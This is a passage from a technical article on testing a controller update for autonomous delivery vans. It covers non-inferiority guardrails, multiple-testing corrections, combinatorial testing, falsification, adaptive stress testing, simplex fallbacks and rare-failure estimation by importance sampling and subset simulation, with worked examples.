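If the engineers had decided in advance to count trips that were more than 20 km/h too fast, about 80,000 trips per version would probably have been enough. Netflix's method is useful when nobody knows where in the distribution a fault will appear, but it needs far more data than such a count to detect a small difference in the extreme tail.

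The ordering can also leave neither version ranked above the other. The variant has slightly more margin than the baseline on ordinary roads and much less in X, so neither version is better at every level. When the test finds such a difference, the developers have to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Guardrails and the burden of proof

A guardrail metric need not improve, but it must not worsen beyond a set margin. It may give little protection if the team accepts a variant whenever the test shows no significant deterioration, because a test as small as the delivery company's would almost never show one.

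A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the variant is worse than the baseline by at least the margin. The variant passes only if the data contradict this assumption, so a test with too little data blocks the release instead of allowing it.

Suppose the company requires the variant's failure rate in X to exceed the baseline's by less than one per 1,000 trips. If the two versions were equally safe there, the company would need about 12,400 X trips with each version for an 80% chance of showing that the variant meets this requirement. That would take about eight months of the whole fleet's ordinary driving, but it might be feasible in a simulator or on a test track. A guardrail on the overall collision rate would not help, because the variant improves that rate.

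Spotify, the music-streaming company, uses non-inferiority tests as part of a fixed rule. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that the company's experiment platform recommends releasing a change only if:

1. at least one success metric has significantly improved;
2. every guardrail metric is significantly within its margin;
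3. no metric has significantly deteriorated; and
4. no quality check has found a fault in the experiment, such as groups of the wrong size.

For a change meant to increase music listening, Spotify might use minutes of podcast listening as a guardrail and also watch for an increase in crashes. The third condition matters because teams choose their own margins, and if a margin is too generous, a metric can be within it and still be significantly worse.

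Success metrics and guardrails need different corrections. Each success metric gives a useless change another chance to look good by luck, so Spotify divides the significance level by the number of success metrics. Guardrails don't need this correction, because a change has to pass all of them and adding another can only make that harder. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes an experiment with two success metrics and ten guardrails. The right level for each success metric is 0.05/2, or 0.025. Dividing by all 12 metrics would give about 0.004 and make real improvements harder to detect for no benefit.

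Requiring a change to pass every guardrail risks rejecting good changes. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore plan experiments so that each test has a smaller chance of missing a good result. They simulated a beneficial change with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. The change passed the decision rule in about 26% of runs without corrections and 86% with them, above the target of 80%.

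### A separate limit for each condition

The criterion closest to situational safety is a floor, a minimum safety standard that the variant must meet in each condition. If the company lists 100 conditions, including X, a variant that falls below the floor in X fails the criterion, however well it performs on dry roads.

It could reject the variant if any condition looks significantly worse. If the variant is equally safe everywhere and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

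1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) demonstrated the problem in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*. They simulated 30 groups of users in which a change had no effect, and separate tests still flagged three of the groups.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of checks. With 100 conditions, each check would use a level of 0.05%. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% but makes real problems harder to detect. Comparing the two versions in X took about 160 X trips per version at the 5% level and would take about 380 at 0.05%. With only 160, the company's chance of detecting the problem would fall from 80% to about 25%.

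Xie and colleagues, whose method Snap uses for its A/B tests, prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised, and it detects more real effects when many groups are affected. Schultzberg argues against it for release decisions. He cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects tested in a large set of online experiments were zero, so a looser standard mostly lets through more useless changes.

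This argument concerns claims of improvement. In a safety check, a false alarm leads to an investigation, while a missed problem can lead to collisions, which is a reason to prefer more alarms. But the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would hardly help the delivery company, because if X is the only dangerous condition among 100, its result will usually have to meet the same 0.05% level as under Bonferroni.

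The company could instead check all 100 conditions at the 5% level and retest the flagged ones with new runs. A safe variant would have about five false alarms in the first round, so only a few conditions would need extra runs. If the second round used a 1% level, the chance of wrongly rejecting a safe variant would be about 5%.

A stricter gate would require proof that the variant meets the floor in every condition. Like Spotify's guardrails, this gate needs no correction for false passes. But if each check had an 80% chance of passing a safe variant, the variant's chance of passing all 100 checks would be about 2 in 10 billion. To approve a safe variant 80% of the time, each check would need a 99.8% chance of passing it, which takes about 3.3 times as many runs in every condition.

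Random sampling makes this worse because it yields very few runs in rare conditions. An adaptive experiment, which moves users to whichever version seems better, can yield even fewer. Li and colleagues warn in *Beyond ATE* that trying too hard to limit losses during such an experiment can leave too little data on small groups and rare clinical conditions. The company would do better to decide in advance how many runs each condition needs and do them in simulation or on a test track.

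If X is on the list but the test contains no X trips, a gate that rejects only on signs of harm will pass the variant, while a gate that requires proof of safety will reject it. If X is not on the list, neither gate checks it.

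## Searching for conditions in which a controller fails

A limit for each condition is only as good as the list of conditions, but once a condition is on the list, testing it is cheap. The delivery company's variant fails on one trip in 20 in condition X, standing water at night. The chance that n trips in X all end safely is 0.95^n, which drops below 5% at the 59th trip:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

The company has a 95% chance of seeing the variant fail at least once in 59 trips in X. In ordinary use, the same fault causes five failures per million trips, so the company would need about 599,000 trips for the same chance. That is about 10,000 times as many, because only one trip in 10,000 falls in X.

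Someone has to propose X before those trips can be saved, and nobody at the company has. Engineers can guess at dangerous conditions from experience, and several methods automate the guessing, usually in simulation.

### Combinations of factors

Combinatorial testing starts with a list of factors, such as road surface, light and load, and a few values for each. Testers have to divide continuous factors, such as speed, into bands to get these values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a t-way combination as a choice of values for t of the factors. For example, "standing water, night" is a 2-way combination, and "standing water, night, full load" is a 3-way one.

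The team then builds a covering array, a set of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. The set can be small because each test contains many combinations. With 20 factors, one test contains 190 pairs of values.

Suppose each of the 20 factors has five values. A random test contains any given pair with a probability of 1/25. After 208 random tests, the expected number of missing pairs is below one, so at least one set of 208 tests must cover them all. The same argument gives a sufficient number of tests for larger combinations:

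| Factors per combination | Combinations to cover | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 208 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,478 |
| 4 | 3 million | About 9,300 |
| 6 | 606 million | About 316,000 |
| All 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10¹³ |

If the company lists standing water as a road surface and night as a light level, a test set that covers every pair will include X, even if no engineer has thought of combining the two. But a single run in X would expose the variant's fault only 5% of the time. The company could run each of the 208 tests 59 times, for a total of about 12,300 simulated trips. That is about 2% of the 599,000, and it gives the same 95% chance of exposing the fault if the fault depends only on water and darkness.

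The method works well if most faults involve few factors. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports a finding by NIST, the US standards institute, that combinations of at most four to six factors can trigger all failures. According to research cited in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), testing every pair would detect 70% of faults in real software, and testing every triple would detect 90%.

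Control software may be harder to test this way. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately inserted faults into software that controls trains. Tests covering every pair of factor values caught 52% of the faults on average, and tests covering every 4-way combination caught only 60%. The researchers don't consider this conclusive, and inserted faults may differ from the ones programmers make. They suggest that such tests might catch more faults if they accounted for timing and the system's state. That seems plausible for a van too, because a row of factor values describes one moment, while the controller's behaviour also depends on the seconds before it.

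### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for inputs that make a system violate a stated requirement, including requirements about behaviour over time. The team writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program then calculates a robustness score for each simulated run, which measures how far the run was from violating the requirement. The score is the smallest margin at any moment of the run for an "always" requirement, and the largest for an "eventually" requirement. A negative score means the run violated the requirement.

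Suppose a van must always stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle:

Requirement: always (gap ≥ 2)

Score = smallest gap during the run − 2

The van is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. It starts to brake after half a second, so its stopping distance is 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2a) metres, where a is the deceleration that the road surface allows:

| Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Smallest gap (m) | Score |
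|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23.6 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 35.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 | 39.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 |

A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for the first three runs. The score changes as grip falls and the van gets closer to a violation, so the search reduces grip further.

When there are many inputs, an optimisation algorithm looks for the lowest score. Simulated annealing, which *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions as an example, makes random changes to the inputs and keeps those that lower the score. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that raise the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

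This works only if the score falls gradually as conditions approach a failure. In Google's outage of June 2025, the faulty code ran only after a policy with blank fields arrived. A score such as response time would probably not have changed before that, so the search would have been little better than guessing. The variant's fault in X might be easier to find. Wetter roads reduce the van's margin, so the search would move towards standing water, but darkness would not affect the score until the cameras started to pick up reflections.

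### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification searches for the run with the lowest score, however improbable that run is. Lee and colleagues point out that a search can nearly always find some failure, because an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure instead.

The method uses a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The agent controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. It chooses one at each time step and receives a reward:

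| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance |
| At the end, if the system failed | A fixed bonus |
| At the end, if it did not fail | −d, where d is how far the run was from a failure |

The logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so the agent gets a higher reward for more likely paths. For example, two paths might both end in a collision. If the first consists of three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, its logarithms add up to −6.9. If the second has two disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, its logarithms add up to −9.4, so the agent gets a higher reward for the first path.

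Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, while the FAA was still developing it. The older system, TCAS, consists of many if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis before approval, because their effects on collision risk and the number of alerts are hard to predict.

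ACAS X was clearly better on average. In three sets of simulated encounters, it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues wanted to know when ACAS X would still fail.

The system was available only as a compiled program, so the agent could not see its internal state. The agent chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the agent could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

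The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulation allowed for a pilot to respond, and the pilot then followed the instruction to climb from below the other aircraft. Another case required a fast turn by one aircraft and a fast descent by the other, a combination that Lee and colleagues considered very unlikely in operation. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by a pilot disobeying an instruction or by a sensor error.

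A team deciding whether to release a new version needs to know where it is worse than the old one. Lee and colleagues describe a differential version of the method for this purpose, which runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the new system and the other the baseline. The agent gains the bonus if the new system fails and loses it if the baseline fails, so it looks for likely situations in which only the new system fails.

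The delivery company could use this to look for trips on which the variant crashes and the baseline does not. It could also look for any trip on which the variant crashes and then replay those trips with the baseline, but that search might mostly find crashes that both versions share.

### A test on a commercial truck

Researchers had tried these searches mostly on simple driving programs that crash often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two of them on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper.

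In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck on a motorway. The searches could change only the error in the truck's estimate of the car's position at each moment. The errors followed a normal distribution that widened with distance. For a car 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road was 2 metres. The researchers chose this level of error as an upper limit that a sensor would have to meet, and did not measure it on real sensors.

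Besides adaptive stress testing, they used diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to produce sequences of errors. The method starts with 500 random sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains the model on those and generates new ones. It then repeats the process. For comparison, the researchers also drew errors at random:

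| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | None | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% |

The agent had learned to cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not the truck's failure rate. The random runs are better evidence of that rate. By the rule of three, it is below 1.5 per 1,000 runs with 95% confidence, for this manoeuvre and this distribution of errors. In the same kind of random test, a simple driving model that researchers often use crashed in 40.1% of runs.

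Nearly all the collisions found by adaptive stress testing followed a similar pattern. The agent also added errors to the right that served no purpose, then the errors to the left that caused the crash. Diffusion-based sampling found only nine collisions in its test runs, but they were more varied and much more probable. To avoid four of them, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

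Engineers can learn little from a single strange crash, so the researchers looked for recurring patterns in 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing and found three groups. When they replayed a typical sequence of errors from each group, the truck crashed again in every scenario they tried. They also shifted the car's cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, and the trained agent caused a collision in every run. These results suggest that the search had found a weakness in the planner rather than a coincidence in one scenario.

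The comparison somewhat understates how many runs adaptive stress testing needs. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried 15 settings of the method for 300 runs each, about 4,500 in total, and the collision rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the setting. They also tested only one basic manoeuvre and did not examine whether the failures would occur on a real road.

### MetaOpt and Robusta

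Adaptive stress testing treats the controller as a black box. If engineers can write the controller's algorithm as a mathematical problem, a search can use its structure. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, a tool that does this for the heuristics that manage networks and data centres.

One example is demand pinning, which Microsoft uses to route traffic on its wide-area network. The heuristic sends every small demand along its shortest path and then calculates the best routes for the large ones. This saves time when most demands are small, but the small demands can use up capacity that the large ones need.

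Suppose the links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a detour from A to C can carry 50. Demand is 50 units from A to C, 100 from A to B and 100 from B to C. The heuristic sends the 50 units through B because that path is the shortest. This leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units in total. If the 50 units took the detour, the network would carry all 250.

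MetaOpt searches for the demands I that maximise this loss:

OPT(I) − H(I)

Here H(I) is the traffic that the heuristic carries and OPT(I) is the most that any routing could carry. Computing each value is an optimisation problem, and standard solvers can't handle one optimisation problem inside another. Where necessary, MetaOpt therefore replaces an inner problem with a set of equations that only its best solution satisfies.

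On a large network, MetaOpt found demands for which the loss was 33.9% of total capacity. Real traffic might never look like that, so Namyar and colleagues repeated the search, allowing large demands only between nearby points, as is common in practice. The loss was still 33.4%. On the same problems, MetaOpt found losses 1.7 to 17 times as large as the best result from random search and two other general methods.

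The bad inputs also showed that the heuristic did badly when small demands had to travel a long way, because they took up capacity on many links. Namyar and colleagues changed it to pin a small demand only if its endpoints are close together, and the largest loss MetaOpt could find became 12.5 times smaller.

MetaOpt can also compare two heuristics directly. For two methods of ordering packets in a network switch, it found one stream of 18 packets on which the first method made 6 ordering errors and the second made 37. On another stream, the first made 24 and the second made 11. Comparing average errors would have shown which method did better overall without revealing either case.

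*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes Robusta, a system that uses inputs on which a heuristic does badly to improve programs written by a language model. Robusta starts with an existing heuristic and finds groups of these inputs with MetaOpt and a related tool. The language model gets examples from each group, along with an account of where the heuristic's decisions differed from the best ones. It turns these into suggestions and then writes a program for each group. Robusta chooses among programs by their worst loss instead of their average loss.

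The researchers tested Robusta on demand pinning in a network of 20 nodes, with 1,500 bad inputs that the language model had not seen. The worst loss with Robusta's programs was 0.5% of the original heuristic's, compared with 14% for programs from FunSearch, an earlier method that tests programs on random inputs. Robusta's programs were also better on average.

### Unrealistic failures, tuned variants and empty searches

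A search that rewards collisions may find some that no controller could have avoided. In their study of eight autopilots, Li and colleagues collected examples from earlier work. Other vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 accidents that a tool called AV-Fuzzer generated. They were at fault in all 1,109 accidents in another study, where they moved at constant speed from random starting points.

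A crash can be avoidable even when the controller isn't at fault. For example, a good driver can often avoid a car that runs a red light. But if a team counts unavoidable crashes as failures, it may reject a safe variant or spend months on a defect that doesn't exist.

Li and colleagues calculate, from how quickly a vehicle can brake and accelerate, the hardest test that it can still pass. For example, the tested car waits at a junction while another approaches at the speed limit, and it may go first only if it can clear the junction in time. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight autopilots failed roughly half to three-quarters of the tests, often because they overestimated their ability to get across first, and the eighth failed all of them. Because these tests always left the car a safe choice, the failures are hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

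Comparing the variant with the baseline can also show that a collision was avoidable, if the baseline avoids it in the same situation.

Once a team has found some failures, developers can tune the variant until it passes those cases without making it any safer elsewhere. Robusta, for example, searched for bad inputs only against the original heuristic, and took both the training and the test inputs from that search. The 0.5% figure therefore shows that the new programs overcame the old heuristic's weaknesses, but it gives little information about any new weaknesses. When the researchers moved a program unchanged to a 196-node network, the program's worst loss was 27%, compared with 46% for the original heuristic.

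The remedy is to search again after every change, as Namyar and colleagues did with their modified version of demand pinning. A team can also withhold some failures from the developers and use a different search method for the final check.

When a search finds no failure, the team may not know whether none is possible or the search missed it. Lee and colleagues faced this uncertainty in 82 of their 100 encounters, where their search found no near mid-air collision. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a random test without failures, but it doesn't apply to a search, because a search does not choose conditions as often as they occur. Importance sampling can correct for this in some cases. A search is also limited to the conditions its simulator includes. If the simulator has no reflections on standing water, no search in it, including adaptive stress testing, will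 find the variant's fault.

A team can test how well its search finds faults by planting some. The delivery company could alter the controller so that it misjudges grip on snow, run the search 20 times and count how often it finds the problem. If the search succeeds only twice, then finding no other faults would be weak evidence that there are none.

### Formal verification and fallbacks

Formal verification can prove that a violation is impossible, which no search can do. Engineers describe the system in a mathematical model, and a program either checks every state the model can reach or constructs a proof that the requirement always holds. Lee and colleagues note that these methods are hard to apply to large and complex systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. If a theorem prover fails to find a proof, the requirement may still hold.

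The delivery company might prove that its controller always stops in time if the grip estimate is accurate to within 5%. But the variant's problem in X is the estimate, and the company could hardly prove that it is that accurate there, because it would need a mathematical model of how water, headlights and a camera lens interact.

The company could instead limit the harm from a wrong estimate. In a design often called a simplex architecture, a simple monitor watches the complex controller that normally drives. If the complex controller is about to enter a state from which a simple, verified fallback controller could not keep the system safe, the monitor hands control to the fallback. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which are much smaller than the complex controller.

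For the van, the fallback could be a routine that brakes in a straight line. Suppose that an obstacle may appear 40 metres ahead and the van must stop 2 metres short of it, after half a second's delay. The monitor must then keep the speed v low enough that

0.5v + v²/(2a) ≤ 38

If the road allows a deceleration of 3 m/s², the limit is about 49 km/h. This limit protects the van in X even if nobody has thought of X, provided the road there does allow 3 m/s² and the van detects the obstacle at 40 metres. The monitor must not use the variant's grip estimate to choose a, or it will have the same error as the variant.

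On a dry road that allows braking at 7 m/s², the van could safely drive at 71 km/h, but the monitor would still limit it to 49 km/h. The company could raise the limit only if it had a separate, reliable way to tell that the road is dry.

Aviation also uses separate layers of protection. Katz and colleagues describe collision avoidance as the last layer, after flight planning and air traffic control, and as an independent safeguard against errors in the rest of the system. They cite an estimate that the collision avoidance system TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8, even if only one of the two aircraft carries it. However, TCAS is complex and needs extensive testing of its own.

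### What practitioners find usable

Most of these methods come from researchers, who seldom have to fit them into a company's test process. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker to judge 17 published methods for testing automated driving, 16 of which generate critical scenarios.

The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant and already used techniques similar to some of them, such as subset simulation, which reaches rare failures through a series of less rare steps. They said subset simulation works less well when a scenario has many variables. They particularly valued a method that constructs the hardest scenarios a vehicle can still handle, because differences between systems are clearest near the limits of safety. They also thought CoCoMagic, which searches for scenarios in which two versions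 of a system behave differently, could help them test new versions.

They were more doubtful about methods that simply reward violations of a requirement, such as speeding, since the resulting scenarios could be unrealistic or hard to interpret. They also questioned whether tiny changes to the pixels of a camera image match anything a real camera would record. But they took seriously a method that prints misleading patterns on a pedestrian's clothes. In their own work, they had seen pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background go partly or completely undetected.

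Some of the obstacles were practical. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings of real drives, which its tools could not freely modify, so a search had little to vary. Several methods needed a long chain of separate tools. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, since each paper reports results on its own systems and scenarios.

These are opinions from one company, and the practitioners gave them after hearing presentations of the papers, not after trying the methods.

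## Estimating the probability of rare failures in simulation

A search that finds a crash proves that the variant can fail, but engineers also need to know how often it would fail before they decide whether to release it. In a fleet that makes a million trips a day, a fault that causes one crash per million trips would cause about one a day, while a fault that causes one per ten billion trips would cause one about every 27 years. A search might find either fault in an afternoon, and the engineers could not tell from the crash alone which kind they had found.

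The company needs a failure rate for trips as they occur on the road, both to calculate average safety and to check the limit for a single condition. It can't get that rate from the share of search runs that end in a crash, such as the share in the truck study by Warner and colleagues.

### The error of random simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate trips in the same proportions as on the road and count the failures. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. If the failure probability is p and the team simulates n trips, it can expect np failures, give or take about √(np). The relative error is therefore

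√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance, which is the square of this relative error. Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures, however rare they are. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same result in terms of samples, stating that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² samples.

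The variant fails in condition X (standing water at night) on five of every million trips overall. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires 100/0.000005, or 20 million, simulated trips, and about a third of such estimates would still be off by more than 10%. If each trip took a minute to simulate, one processor would need 38 years.

Aviation requires even lower failure rates. Katz and colleagues point out that if a near mid-air collision has a probability of 10⁻⁹, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters.

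### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of trip x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Let fail(x) be 1 if the trip ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate μ is

μ = Σ p(x) × fail(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × fail(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, but the second sum is an average over trips drawn from q. The team can therefore simulate n trips from q and calculate

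Estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × fail(x), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The weight w(x) makes a trip count for less if the simulation includes it more often than it happens in real operation. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every trip that could fail.

Suppose the company simulates X on half of its trips. The real share is 1 in 10,000, so each X trip has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The variant fails on one X trip in 20, so one simulated trip in 40 ends in a failure in X. All these failures have the same weight, so the error formula still applies, with 1/40 in place of p:

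n = (1 − 0.025)/(0.025 × 0.1²) = 3,900

Those trips would include about 97 failures in X. Multiplying 97 by 0.0002 and dividing by 3,900 gives an estimate of about five failures per million trips, with the same precision as an estimate from 20 million random trips.

With only two conditions, importance sampling amounts to measuring the failure rate in X and multiplying it by X's share of trips. It is more useful when conditions vary continuously, such as water depth or brightness, because each trip then has its own weight.

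A sampling distribution that suits one question can be a poor choice for another. To estimate the variant's overall rate of 15 failures per million trips to within 10%, the company would need about 6.7 million random trips, but 8.9 million if half of them were in X. It would need more because two-thirds of the variant's failures happen on ordinary trips, and only half the simulated trips would be ordinary.

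*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) explains that the best possible q contains only trips that fail, in the same proportions as on the road. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single trip would give the exact answer. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing μ and every way of failing, so practical methods only try to approximate it.

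Finding a good q is harder when a trip involves many random events, because the trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the simulation makes each of 100 gusts of wind 10% more likely than in reality, the trip's weight is 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00007. Small mismatches can therefore produce very unequal weights, and a few trips may determine most of the estimate. According to the same paper, the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities, though a well-designed q reduces it.

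### The cross-entropy method

Nobody at the company has thought of X, so nobody can decide to simulate it on half the trips. The cross-entropy method looks for a suitable sampling distribution automatically. It needs a score for how close each trip came to failure, like the robustness score in falsification, and a family of distributions to choose from. It then works in rounds:

1. Simulate a batch of trips, starting with the real mix of conditions.
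2. Select the worst tenth by score.
3. Fit a new sampling distribution to those trips, weighting each by p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat with the new distribution until the worst tenth consists of failures.
5. Fit the distribution to the failures, and use it for the final estimate.

If a third of the worst trips in the first batch involve standing water, the method includes standing water in a third of the trips in the second batch. If darkness makes wet trips worse, the method then increases the share of dark trips as well.

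For a numerical example, suppose one number z describes how severe the conditions are. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a van crashes if z exceeds 4.42, which happens on about five trips per million. If the method adjusts only the mean and uses large batches, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Mean of z in the simulation | Worst tenth starts at | Mean for the next round |
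|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6, beyond the crash level | 4.6 |

With a mean of 4.6, about 58% of simulated trips end in a crash. Although the weights are unequal, about 500 trips beyond those used in the three rounds are enough to estimate the crash probability with an error of 10%.

Katz and colleagues describe the method as a systematic way to adapt the sampling distribution when estimating the risk of aircraft collisions. But like falsification, it works only if the score changes before a failure occurs.

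### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't try to reach a rare failure in one step. It splits the probability into a chain of more common events, each of which includes the next:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level)

The team splits a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ into six steps, each with a probability of about 0.1. It simulates 1,000 random trips and sorts them by safety margin. The margin of the 100th worst trip becomes the first level. The program then makes small random changes to the 100 worst trips to produce about 1,000 new ones, all with margins at or below that level. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which accepts or rejects each change so that the new batch keeps the proportions these trips have in reality. The 100th worst trip in the new batch sets the second level, and the process repeats until about a tenth of a batch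 fails.

The process takes about 6,000 trips. If the trips were independent, each step would add 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the relative variance. The six steps would add up to 0.054, a relative error of about 23%. Random simulation would need about 18 million trips for the same precision. In practice, the error is larger because each new trip resembles the one it came from.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) cites advice to use steps with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Very small steps in the safety margin require many rounds, and very large ones leave few trips to continue from.

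### Failures that arise in several separate ways

Both methods can miss faults if a controller has several unrelated ones. If the first batch happens to include trips close to one fault, the next batch concentrates there, and the simulation may no longer reach the others.

Helal and Elvira combine the two methods to prevent this. Their method keeps several sampling distributions and selects the worst trips from each instead of from the whole batch. It then assigns each trip to the distribution that fits it best and updates each distribution separately, which makes the distributions less likely to converge on the same fault.

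The tests used mathematical functions with known failure probabilities. One function had four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The new method found all four regions, while a competing algorithm based on the cross-entropy method found only two. The new method's typical error was about 4.5% with four distributions and 200 samples from each per round. But with fewer distributions than regions, it converged on the most probable points, and a team testing a real controller doesn't know how many regions there are.

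Another test had one failure region but up to 100 random inputs. With 80 inputs, an older method that combines subset simulation with importance sampling estimated the failure probability at 5.56 × 10⁻¹². The true value was 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, about 42 million times higher. The older method's reported coefficient of variation was only 50%, so a user could have thought the estimate was roughly right. The new method's two versions gave 2.13 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.52 × 10⁻⁴. The test functions are much simpler than a driving simulator, and all the results come from the new method's developers.

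*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also applies importance sampling, in this case to language models. The method alters a copy of a model so that it produces a rare output more often, then weights the results by the original model's probabilities. For outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The models were small, and most of the events were the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word). With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, errors at the 95th percentile averaged about a factor of 16 for the rarest events. That may be enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but a gate with a narrow margin would need more precision.

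### What a finite number of runs can guarantee

The error formulas describe typical errors, while a gate may need an upper limit that holds with a stated confidence. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive such a limit for importance sampling. They draw a share α of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the real mix. This is called a defensive mixture, and it ensures that no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). After N runs, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

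m + √(2V × ln(2/β)/N) + 7 × W × ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here m is the estimate, and V is the variance of the weighted results. Dietrich and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs and a permitted error probability of one in a million, the limit was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for an ordinary limit from random simulation. In a second test, on adaptive cruise control, the limit also approached the true value faster than the ordinary one.

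Neither failure was very rare. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least 8.6/N. The company would therefore need at least 1.7 million runs to lower the limit to five per million, however well it chose the sampling distribution. With the 3,900 trips from the worked example, the limit would be at least 4,400 per million.

The company can get a much lower upper limit if it estimates only the failure rate in X. About 97 failures in 1,950 X trips give an upper limit of about 6% for that rate, or about six X failures per million trips overall. The limit is lower because the calculation uses the known weight of each X trip, 0.0002, whereas the general formula allows weights of up to 2. But this limit doesn't cover failures in any other condition.

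### A sampling distribution that misses failures

Suppose the company simulates X on 99% of 10,000 trips. It will see about 495 failures in X and estimate the variant's overall failure rate at five per million, with an apparent error of about 4%. The true rate is 15 per million. The estimate misses the other ten because they occur on ordinary trips, and the simulation includes only about 100 of those.

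The method is still correct on average, but a company that runs the simulation once will almost certainly see only the low figure. There is a one in 1,000 chance that one of those 100 ordinary trips fails. That failure would have a weight of about 100 and raise the estimate by 10,000 per million. Averaged over many repetitions, these rare jumps add the missing ten per million.

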